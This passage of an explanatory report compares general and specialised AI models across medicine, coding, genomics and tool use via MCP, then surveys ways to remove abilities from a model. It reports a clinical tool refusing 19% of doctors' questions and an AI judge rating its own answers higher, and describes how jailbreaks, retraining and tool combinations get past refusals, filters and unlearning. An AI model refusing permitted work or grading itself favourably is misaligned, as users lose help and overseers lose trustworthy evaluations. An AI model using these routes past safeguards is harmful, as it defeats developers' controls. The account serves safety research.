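A doctor with a clinical question can ask a general chatbot or a product made for doctors, such as OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI. Both products use language models, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, but their makers don't disclose which ones or how they trained them.

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared these two products with three general models, and the general models won. In June 2026 the team published a fuller study in *Nature Medicine*, with newer models and three tests:

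- 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.
- 500 items from HealthBench, which scores longer answers against doctors' criteria.
- 100 questions that doctors at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, had asked a version of GPT during their work. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system wrote them.

Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, reports the scores:

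| System | Exam questions | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' own questions (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google's AI search summary | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Some of the gaps on the exam were tiny, with Claude beating OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500. The gaps on HealthBench were much larger, and on the doctors' own questions the clinical products did no better than the summary in Google's search results. The physicians' safety ratings didn't differ significantly between systems. UpToDate refused 19% of the doctors' questions, compared with 1–3% for the general models, though some hospitals might prefer a refusal to a confident wrong answer.

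*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that both companies attacked the study. Peer reviewers had already warned that the general models' training data may have included answers to the exam and HealthBench questions, so the team added the 100 hospital questions. UpToDate objected that this sample was small, that outsiders couldn't reproduce it, and that the raters had no rigorous standard for a correct answer. OpenEvidence alleged a conflict of interest because the researchers had asked for access to its system to build what it called a competing product. The researchers stand by the study and say they followed the disclosure rules. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who wasn't involved, found the hospital questions the most convincing part, but thought the rating method favoured general chatbots because they write more fluently.

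Later that month, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In this study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. They judged answers in their own specialties, again without knowing which systems wrote them. Each system's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, so a system that won 50 comparisons out of 100, lost 30 and tied 20 would score +20.

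| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence ran this survey and paid the physicians, although outside researchers agreed the method and analysed the results. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% finished. About half of those had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among the others. Every system came out ahead on accuracy when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. But OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, so length doesn't explain its lead over them.

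The most likely reason for the conflict is that each study took its questions from users of the system that won. Adam Rodman, a Boston physician who directs AI programmes, told Spichak that he looks up simple facts such as drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. If many doctors do the same, each study used questions that suited the system that won.

This can't explain the HealthBench results, though. Both studies used HealthBench questions, yet the general models led by at least 14 points in one study and OpenEvidence led in the other. The studies graded answers differently. The *Nature Medicine* study used a panel of three AI models to score them, while Feng and colleagues had physicians compare two answers side by side. Feng and colleagues also tried AI judges and found that GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much more highly than the physicians did. But the AI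 judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, so AI judges favouring their own answers is at most part of the explanation.

A hospital choosing between these systems would therefore learn more from testing them on its own doctors' questions than from either ranking. It would also need to track patient outcomes, which neither study did.

Comparisons like these can't easily isolate the effect of specialisation, because the systems also differ in size and age. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* makes this point about its own results. MedGemma's larger version often came second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The general models may have been newer or larger, so this doesn't show that medical training is useless.

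### One model before and after specialising

Programming contests provide cleaner evidence, because developers have published scores for the same model before and after they specialised it. OpenAI's general model o1 had a rating of 1673 on Codeforces, a contest website. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes how OpenAI turned it into o1-ioi, the hand-tuned system that competed in the 2024 olympiad and that o3 later beat on the same problems:

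1. Further training on programming raised the rating to 1807.
2. A filter that threw out programs that failed the sample tests raised it to 2092.
3. A full selection procedure raised it to 2214. The system wrote thousands of programs for a problem, ran them on test inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and submitted programs from the best groups.

Specialising therefore added 541 points, but a better general model, o3, then scored another 510 points higher, reaching 2724 without a hand-designed procedure. It had learned in training to do some of the same checking itself. For example, it would write a slow but simple program and compare its outputs with those of a faster one.

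NVIDIA has since specialised a much stronger model. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained NVIDIA's general model Nemotron-3-Ultra on solutions written by another general model, GLM-5.2. On the 2025 olympiad, with one attempt at each problem, the original model earned 45.5% of the points and the specialised model earned 59.4%, which was still below GLM-5.2's 66.0%.

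The researchers then gave the specialist many attempts at each problem. In each of up to five rounds, it wrote up to 200 programs, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used their scores to write the next batch. With an earlier version of the model, this raised the 2025 score from 304 to 502 out of 600.

NVIDIA ran a version of this system during the 2026 olympiad, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4, while the best human scored 498.27 and a gold medal required 361.12. However, the system used up to 760 of NVIDIA's most powerful chips. NVIDIA also changed the system for the live contest, for example by having it write 1,000 programs in the last round. These changes may not have helped much, since the standard procedure averaged 521.7 in five later runs and once reached 545.8.

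Repeated attempts, and the computing power to make them, probably contributed more to this result than the specialised training. Giving GLM-5.2 the same procedure and chips would test this. NVIDIA compressed the specialist to run 3.7 times faster so that it could make more attempts, even though this cut its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. That is a good trade when a computer can quickly tell which attempts succeeded, but a doctor who received 200 different diagnoses would have no such test.

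### Where specialised systems lead

Specialised tools have a clearer advantage when the training data look nothing like ordinary text and the goal is a precise measurement. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, concludes that purpose-built biology tools still outperform large biology models on specific tasks.

One task in *Benchmarking DNA foundation models for genomic and genetic tasks* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) was to identify which small differences in DNA change how active a gene is. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means always ranking a real cause above a difference with no effect. Two specialised models, AlphaGenome and Enformer, scored 0.80 and 0.77, while the best general DNA model scored 0.65. The specialised models had been trained to predict laboratory measurements along the genome, which is close to what the task required,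 while the general models had only learned patterns in DNA sequences.

The general models did better on a different task, telling disease-causing mutations from common harmless ones. The best of them scored 0.73, against 0.69 for Enformer. The results don't clearly support NTI's claim that specialists also lead in predicting how active genes are. The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged only 0.129 for Enformer and 0.137 for the best general model.

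These "general" models are general only within DNA and cannot do language tasks. The researchers also did not fine-tune them, and NTI says fine-tuning might close the gap. Some specialised tools are becoming broader. RFdiffusion3, a protein-design tool released in December 2025, does jobs that used to require several separate models, and runs about ten times faster than its predecessor.

Weather is another field where the data are mostly measurements. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's hurricane-forecasting model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the main conventional weather models. This is strong evidence that a narrow system can be excellent at its task. The result doesn't include a comparison with a general-purpose model, but a language model has no obvious way to match it except by calling a weather model as a tool.

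Specialised models can also outperform general ones on text tasks that depend on local rules. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a 0.1-billion-parameter language model trained on one hospital's records to sort patients' messages. It beat Qwen2.5-7B, a general model about 70 times larger, and HuatuoGPT-II, a medical language model. HuatuoGPT-II's training might cover how a diabetes drug works, but not which of the hospital's categories a request for more of it belongs in. The comparison was uneven because only the small model had trained on the hospital's records, but many organisations would face the same choice in practice. The result shows that general medical training is no substitute for training on the exact task.

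MedGemma's results in psychiatry show a similar pattern within a single model. In *PsychiatryBench*, it averaged 78.5%, close to the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%, and outperformed nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders. But it scored 81.7% on writing management plans and 87.7% on series of linked questions, where the best general models reached about 96%. Classifying a disorder means choosing from a fixed list, whereas writing a management plan requires combining the diagnosis with everything else about the patient.

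### When it pays to try a cheap model first

A slightly worse model can be the better choice if it costs much less. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images, and that its small version needed about one five-hundredth as much computation as the most expensive model in the comparison.

A company doesn't have to use one model for everything. It can send each request to a cheap model first and pass it to an expensive one only if the cheap model can't handle it. Suppose the cheap model costs c per request, the expensive one costs C, and a share e of requests goes on to the expensive model. Every request costs c, and a share e of them costs C as well, so the average cost is c + eC. This saves money if:

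c + eC < C, which is the same as e < 1 − c/C

Suppose, using invented prices, that every request goes first to a model that costs 1 cent, and 20% then go on to one that costs 20 cents. The average cost is 1 + (0.2 × 20) = 5 cents, a quarter of the cost of using the expensive model every time. The table shows how this changes with the share passed on, and what happens if the expensive model costs only 2 cents.

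| Share passed on | Average cost if the expensive model costs 20 cents | Average cost if it costs 2 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 cents | 1.2 cents |
| 20% | 5 cents | 1.4 cents |
| 50% | 11 cents | 2 cents |
| 95% | 20 cents | 2.9 cents |

To pay for itself, the cheap model has to handle slightly more than one request in 20 with the larger price gap, and more than half of all requests with the smaller one.

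But the formula holds only if the system detects every failure by the cheap model. Suppose the cheap model gets 25% of requests wrong, and the system detects errors amounting to only 20% of requests. For the other 5%, users receive wrong answers that the expensive model would have got right. The company saves 15 cents per request, so the saving disappears if each undetected error costs $3 on average (5% × $3 = 15 cents). An awkward sentence in an email probably costs less than that, but a wrong insurance payment may cost far more. Trying a cheap model first is therefore safest when errors are easy to detect, as when a computer can test a program.

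A company could instead use a router to predict which requests are hard and send those straight to the expensive model. At the same prices, the average cost would be (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 20) = 4.8 cents. This saves little extra money, but it saves time on hard requests. The disadvantage is that the router has to estimate how hard a request is before any model has tried to answer it.

The formula favours cheap models, but these aren't necessarily specialised, since the developers of large general models also sell small ones. Specialised training helps if it reduces the share of requests that the cheap model passes on. If it cut that share from 50% to 20%, the average cost would fall from 11 cents to 5. A company that spent $300,000 on the training would recover the money after 5 million requests. If it expected fewer requests than that, it should probably use the small general model as it is.

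### Small models in practice

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by researchers at NVIDIA, makes a broader case for small models. It argues that AI agents mostly use language models for narrow, repetitive tasks, such as turning a request into a correctly formatted command for another program, and that a small model can do these well enough and much more cheaply than a large one. The researchers suggest recording an agent's requests to its model, grouping similar ones, and fine-tuning a small model for each group. A large general model would handle only the requests that need broad knowledge or open-ended conversation.

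NVIDIA's later work on programming partly supports this. Alongside their large specialist, Ficek and colleagues trained a small one that uses 3 billion parameters at a time. Specialised training raised its score on the 2025 olympiad from 21.7% to 48.5%, with one attempt per problem. NVIDIA's large general model, which uses 55 billion at a time, scored 45.5%, but it overtook the small specialist after a much smaller amount of specialised training. Specialised training can make up for a big difference in size, but a company that can afford the larger model may do better by specialising that one.

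Microsoft is pursuing small specialised models commercially. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) announced a compact model for finding security flaws in software. The model runs inside MDASH, which coordinates more than 100 agents that find, confirm and fix flaws. Microsoft designed the small model to handle up to 90% of tasks, and MDASH sends the hardest 10% to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The whole system scored 96% on CyberGym, a test of finding real flaws in large codebases. That was 12 percentage points more than Anthropic's Mythos.

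The 96% is the combined system's score, so it doesn't measure how well the small model would do alone. A system that coordinates many agents might improve Mythos's score too, so the comparison isn't simply between a specialist and a general model.

Microsoft's claim to have halved the cost is based on a comparison with its own previous best version of MDASH, which used GPT-5.4, a smaller version of GPT-5.4 and an OpenAI coding model. The comparison does not show how much cheaper the system is than Mythos. This claim is also easy to misread, because the announcement advertises top performance at half the cost of leading models, and ITPro quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promising security "at half the cost".

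The cheaper model can also handle 90% of tasks while accounting for much less than 90% of the spending. With the invented prices above, passing 10% of requests to the expensive model gives an average cost of 3 cents per request, and 2 of those cents go to the expensive model. Microsoft could move nearly all its tasks to its own model and still pay most of its bill to OpenAI, especially if hard tasks take longer.

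Microsoft makes similar claims for other products. *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the company's Excel model matches GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks and is more cost-efficient. Developers made the model by further training a coding model on spreadsheet work. The claim covers only common tasks, which should be easiest for a specialised model, and users also judge a spreadsheet assistant by how it handles unusual requests.

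Kobsik (2026), in *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier*, reports that besides lower prices, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wants models that the company can swap so that it doesn't depend on one supplier. Kobsik doubts that Microsoft's small models can match the OpenAI models they replace. But other companies are taking a similar approach. Cisco has released small security models, and the Japanese company Sakana has built a product around an orchestrator that sends most work to cheaper specialists and keeps the strongest models for hard cases.

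Figures on which tools people use are patchier than the claims about performance. Spichak reports that more than 80% of physicians use AI tools in their work, and that about 40% use OpenEvidence, by the company's own estimate. Many of them also use general models, so these figures don't show which kind physicians use more. They suggest that a doctor with access to both may see little reason to choose between them.

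## How multimodal models and tool use blur the distinction

People often don't have to choose between a general model and a specialised one. A single network can now handle pictures, sound and movement as well as text, so it can do jobs that used to need separate systems. A general model can also call specialised systems for particular tasks. Both developments make it harder to say how broad an AI system is.

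### One network for text, pictures and movement

A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, such as text and photographs. A neural network can only process numbers, so a language model first turns each token of text into a long list of numbers, called a vector. To make the model multimodal, developers turn other kinds of data into vectors of the same length.

Suppose a customer sends an insurer a photo of a flooded kitchen, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, and asks whether the water reached the sockets. In one common design:

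1. The system cuts the photo into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 14 rows of 14, or 196 squares.
2. A component called an encoder turns the squares into vectors, which also record where each square was.
3. The system puts these vectors in a sequence with the vectors for the words of the question.
4. The network processes the whole sequence together. In each layer, the vector for "sockets" can draw on information from the squares that show the wall.
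5. The model writes its answer one token at a time, as it would for a question without a photo.

Developers train the model on huge numbers of pictures with accompanying text, such as captions. The model has to predict the text, and it does this better if the vectors carry information about what is in the picture.

Sound works in much the same way. The system cuts a recording into very short slices, measures how strong each pitch is in each slice, and encodes the results as vectors. A model that controls a robot has to produce movements as well as take in pictures. If a gripper can open up to 10 cm, developers could divide that range into 256 steps of about 0.4 mm and give each step its own token. The model then outputs a movement as it would a word, and a program converts the token into a command for the motor.

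Before multimodal models, the insurer might have used one system to read scanned letters, another to transcribe phone calls and another to classify damage in photos. Information can get lost between such systems, as it can between agents. If the damage classifier reports only "severe water damage", later systems can't determine whether the water reached the sockets. A multimodal model can compare the letter with the photo directly.

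It may still contain specialised parts. Developers often train the image encoder separately, and Intern-S1-Pro needed an extra component for instrument readings. The insurer buys one system, but the developer may have had to add a part for each new kind of data.

### What multimodal models still get wrong

Multimodal models still make mistakes about pictures that most people wouldn't. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, some with pictures. One question shows mugs of coffee and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

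The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many questions involved pictures, but longer reasoning also helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols. This is consistent with the encoder sometimes losing a detail, because reasoning can't recover something the vectors don't contain.

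The questions came in groups of four close variants. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the variants, the average for the top five fell to 85.8%. Consistency matters a lot in practice. If each claim includes ten photos and a model reads each photo correctly 97% of the time, it will get all ten right in about 74% of claims (0.97¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent.

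An insurer's real error rate might be lower than that, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports that models are consistently weak on visual tasks that people find easy. Its 2,876 questions cover seven kinds of perception, from reading text in images to visual tracking. Both tests are good evidence that the weakness exists, but neither measures how often a model will misread an ordinary photo of a kitchen.

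### How a model calls a tool

Even a model that can process many kinds of data can't look up tomorrow's weather by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only writes a structured request, which other software carries out before returning the result to the model.

Suppose someone in Leeds asks an assistant whether to take an umbrella tomorrow afternoon. The assistant uses a general model, and its developer has connected it to a specialised weather model. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the process into five steps, which here would be:

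1. The application sends the model the question and a list of tools. The entry for the forecasting tool gives its name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs, which are a place and a time.
2. The model replies with a tool call instead of an answer. The call consists of the tool's name, "Leeds", and tomorrow's date with the hours from noon to six.
3. The application passes these inputs to the weather model, which returns a 70% chance of rain and winds of 50 km/h.
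4. The application sends this result to the general model, along with the question and the earlier call.
5. The general model answers that rain is likely, but that a coat with a hood would be better than an umbrella in that wind.

At the last step, the model could instead make another tool call, for example to check the train times. Many AI agents are built around this loop, which continues until the model stops calling tools.

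The general model receives only the weather tool's description and the forecast it returns. It has no direct way to distinguish a supercomputer's forecast from one produced by a neural network or a table of average rainfall. The developer can therefore replace the weather model with a better one without changing the general model.

How well a model uses tools depends partly on its training. For common operations such as editing files and controlling a browser, Anthropic trained Claude on thousands of successful examples in a fixed format. Claude uses the tools in those examples more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. Having too many tools can also make a model less accurate, and OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 at the start of a turn. If an application has more, newer OpenAI models can search for the ones they need and load them partway through a task.

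### A shared standard

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how developers used to write a separate connection for every data source. Connecting 10 assistants to 50 services this way could require 500 connections. With a shared standard, each assistant and each service has to support the standard only once, for a total of 60 implementations.

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to provide such a standard. It has since donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*.

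The application the user sees, such as a chat program, is called the host. A service offers tools by running a program called a server. The host creates a client for each server it connects to, and the client passes messages between the two. A weather company could run one server and make its forecasts available to any assistant that supports MCP.

The client first requests a list of the server's tools. In the example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server lists one weather tool, which takes a city name or zip code. The client then sends a call with "New York" as the location, and the server returns 72°F and partly cloudy. If a call contains a mistake, such as a date in the past, the server can return an error describing the problem so the model can try again.

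Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host and each server receives only what it needs. A weather company, for example, would learn that someone wanted a forecast for Leeds, but not that the user was planning a wedding there. The standard also recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

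A new version of the Model Context Protocol, released in July 2026, made every request self-contained, so any copy of a server can answer it. This makes it easier to serve very large numbers of users. The project reported at the time that developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### Which model can forecast the weather?

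Neither model alone could have answered the question about the umbrella. The weather model can't process the question, and the general model could only have given a guess based on Leeds's usual weather at that time of year.

When a general model uses a weather model to answer a question, the forecasting skill is in the weather model. The general model interprets the user's request, picks the right tool and turns the numbers into advice. A different general model would probably give the same forecast in different words, but a worse weather model would make the forecast worse.

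The general model can also spoil a good forecast. If a user in Australia asks about Newcastle and the model requests the weather for the English city, the result could be an excellent forecast for the wrong hemisphere. Suppose the weather model is right about rain 90% of the time, the general model requests the right place and time in 95% of cases, and a forecast for the wrong place is right half the time. The whole system is then right 88% of the time:

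(0.95 × 90%) + (0.05 × 50%) = 88%

Suppose a general model relies on a weather model that is right 90% of the time. Even a perfect general model would raise the whole system's accuracy only to 90%. Improving the weather model to 95% instead would raise it to nearly 93%. This example is invented, but it shows why a company might gain more from improving its specialised model than from buying a better general one.

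With other tools, most of the ability is in the general model. If the model writes a program to compare two mortgages and a tool runs it, the tool contributes only the arithmetic. A payment calculator is in between, since a general model can usually do the sum itself but makes more mistakes.

This complicates the forecast about which kind of AI will do most of the work. People in Leeds would say they had asked a general model, although a specialised one predicted the rain. An observer could conclude that general models had won by counting the systems that users talk to, or that specialised models had won by counting the systems that do the technical work.

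Tool use also means that a general model's weakness in a field is only limited reassurance about what people can do with it. The same five steps would work if the tool designed proteins instead of forecasting rain.

### What 177,000 tools do

The largest study of these tools so far is *How are AI agents used?* by Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute (Stein, 2026), which covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that mentioned MCP servers and had at least one star from a user, then added servers from a public registry called Smithery and two well-known lists. From these 73,338 candidates, Stein removed duplicates, unrated projects and anything that wasn't a server with clearly defined tools. This left 19,388 servers, with about nine tools each.

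Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read information, such as ticket listings. Reasoning tools analyse it, as a calculator does. Action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools, and they agreed with Claude's classification 81% of the time.

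Stein also had monthly download figures for some of the servers.

| What the tool does | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads information | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Analyses information | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Acts on something outside the model | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Developers had published more tools for reading than for acting, but people downloaded action tools about twice as much. Action tools' share of downloads had recently risen from 27% to 65% in 16 months. Among servers published by registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%.

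Much of the increase came from tools that let a model operate a web browser or a whole computer. Stein calls these general-purpose tools, in contrast to narrow ones that connect to a single service. They were 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads. Checkers agreed with Claude less often about this distinction (72% of the time), so these two figures are less certain.

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools supported jobs with moderate stakes, such as administering computer systems. Medical tools, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions. The main exception was finance, where the number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

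These figures are much better evidence of what people are building and trying out than of what AI agents do. Someone can download a tool and never use it. A company that sets up a new virtual machine every morning may download the same tool every day, while a chatbot user who switches on a ready-made connection may not appear in the data. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures, and tools that companies keep private are missing.

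Stein also had to assume that each download of a server meant one use of every tool on it. If a browser server has five tools for reading pages and fifteen for clicking and typing, each download counts as 75% action-tool use, even if the user only wants the model to read the news. This could exaggerate the share of action tools, especially since browser servers became so popular.

The early figures are also based on far fewer downloads, about 80,000 in January 2025 compared with 14 million in February 2026, so a few popular servers could have strongly affected the starting share. The shift towards action tools is large enough that it is probably real, but the 65% does not measure how much of agents' work changes something in the world.

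### Systems that change after testing

In December 2024, someone published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot four months later, and OpenAI did the same four months after that. Anyone who installed the unofficial server could connect a model to their calendar without waiting for the model's developer to add the feature.

What an AI system can do therefore depends on all of its parts, and can change without retraining. Suppose an auditor tests the umbrella assistant and finds that it can only talk about the weather. The next day its operator connects a calendar and an email account. The assistant can now move a picnic to Sunday and email the guests, although the model is the same one the auditor tested.

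Someone other than the operator might make the change. The weather company could add a tool for booking taxis to its server, and MCP lets the server notify connected clients that its list of tools has changed. If the host accepts the new list automatically, the model can start booking taxis. Servers can also attach notes about how their tools behave, but under the standard, clients are not to trust these notes unless they trust the server.

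General-purpose tools make a system's range even harder to determine. Stein points out that ChatGPT could reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login details, or by running code with an access key. An auditor who looked only for a Google Drive tool would miss the other two routes, which is one reason restricting tools is a limited safeguard.

Auditors can't test every combination of tools. Twenty tools make 190 pairs, and 200 tools make 19,900, before counting longer sequences. Most will be harmless or useless, but a tool that reads private files and a tool that sends email can together leak information that neither could leak alone.

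The supply of tools is also growing faster than people could write them by hand. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026, counting only cases where the AI left a clear trace. If agents begin to write tools for themselves as they need them, public lists of tools will become a poor guide to what agents can do.

Giving a system more tools broadens what it can do but does not necessarily make it more autonomous, since its operator can still require a person to approve each action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise treats capability, autonomy and external access as separate factors in how severe a risk is.

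The model still matters, because a tool is of little use to a model that can't use it properly. Connecting a model that misreads charts to a stock exchange won't make it a good trader. Testing a model by itself is therefore still worthwhile, and Kelly and colleagues left tools out of their exam so that the scores would reflect only the models. But a model that miscounts coffee mugs might get the right answer if it could call a program built for counting objects, so its exam score doesn't show how well a product built on it will count.

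## Whether a general model can be made narrow

Auditors can't foresee every tool that someone might connect to a general model, so a developer may want the model itself to lack certain abilities. Suppose the developer wants a model that can do almost anything except virology, because some virology could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer has five main options, listed from shallowest to deepest.

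| Method | What the developer does | What stays in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and refusals | Tells or trains the model to decline virology questions | All its virology |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Runs separate software that blocks virology questions and answers | All its virology |
| Unlearning | Trains the finished model to do badly at virology | Much of its virology, in a suppressed form |
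| Filtering training data | Removes virology texts before training | Whatever slipped past the filter or follows from other subjects |
| Removable parts | Trains the model to store virology in particular parameters, then deletes them | Whatever leaked into the rest of the model |

### Refusals and filters

The easiest way to narrow a general model is to instruct it, and better wording helps. Lei and colleagues found that narrow assistants refused many more off-topic questions when short additions to the prompt pointed them back to their role or the user's request. Developers can also train a model to refuse, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities. The knowledge is still there, so a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the model's rules) or a little more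 training can bring it out.

A filter reads each question and answer and blocks those on a forbidden subject, so it can catch some of what the model fails to refuse. It works only while the developer controls how people use the model, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filter out. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that people have found low-effort jailbreaks that get past such filters even on companies' own servers.

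### Unlearning

Unlearning changes the model's parameters after training. One leading method, RMU, pushes the model's internal representations of texts on the unwanted subject towards a random pattern, while keeping its representations of other texts the same. The model then does badly on the subject even when it doesn't refuse.

Retraining quickly reverses unlearning. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, applied RMU, an unlearning method, to a small model that had learned biology from Wikipedia. After 50 steps of further training, on 13 million tokens, the model predicted biology text as well as one that had never unlearned anything. Models trained without the biology articles needed 325 to 350 steps to match it, so most of the knowledge had probably survived the unlearning.

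People can even undo unlearning by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method called circuit breaking and found that further training on ordinary text unrelated to biology soon made it ineffective. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents might restore the dangerous knowledge without realising it.

### Leaving the subject out of the training data

A model can't reveal what it never learned, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the unwanted subject before training. They worked with biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Their filter had three steps:

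1. A language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of documents passed and stayed in.
3. A small classifier read the rest and estimated whether each was really about the unwanted subject. The researchers removed those that scored above a threshold.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. For the main stage of training, the researchers skipped it and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier only in one version of a shorter final stage, where it roughly halved the number of documents removed.

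They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, and gave them multiple-choice questions about the removed subject. A model could score 46% on the standard questions by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version of the test, where the models couldn't compare the choices, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Filtering did not appear to damage their general knowledge.

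The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood. That isn't much protection against a well-funded attacker, because each attack took only about 17 hours on two powerful chips. Getting the right text may be harder, since the documents and questions used here cost more than $200,000 to make, and a genuinely dangerous set might need rarer expertise.

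Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A model with a search engine could therefore recover some of the missing knowledge, although its user could also read the same papers. Circuit breaking helped because it made models fail even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the text.

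Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing unwanted behaviour. Researchers who removed toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the difference arises because explaining a laboratory technique requires precise facts that appear in few documents, whereas being rude requires no specific knowledge.

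### Filtering words instead of documents

An article about an indoor farm may mention *E. coli* in one sentence. A document-level filter has to either discard the whole article or keep that sentence. Rathi and Radford's filter works on individual tokens, so it can remove the medical words and keep the rest.

The researchers tried to keep a model from learning medicine, which they chose as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, while preserving its knowledge of biology. A classifier used the words on both sides of each token to label it as medical or not, since "virus" could refer to a disease or to malicious software. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but learned nothing from predicting them. In the other, the researchers also replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

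They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a bigger effect on larger models. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance. Their performance fell slightly in biology and didn't fall in more distant subjects.

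The model with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as many tokens of retraining to recover its medical ability as the largest RMU model did. The filtered model was also easier to train to refuse. After the same refusal training, it declined medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without declining many more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford think this is because it only has to separate unfamiliar words from familiar ones. But it struggles to tell one removed field from another, such as neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily give it different rules for each.

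Labelling is the weak point in filtering training data. The best classifier tested disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and making it even slightly worse made filtering much less effective. Developers can compensate by removing anything that looks remotely medical, but then the model learns less about everything else. Much larger models might also learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

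Some users need the knowledge that filtering would remove, as a doctor needs medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a version with the missing subject restored. The developer would then have to train and run a second model.

### Keeping knowledge in a removable part

A developer can instead train on everything but control where the model stores each subject. Normally every training text adjusts parameters throughout the model, so its knowledge of biology ends up mixed with everything else. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small slice of each layer for biology and treated texts in three ways:

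- For texts labelled as biology, the whole model ran but only the reserved slice learned.
- For texts labelled as something else, they switched the slice off, so the rest of the model learned to work without it.
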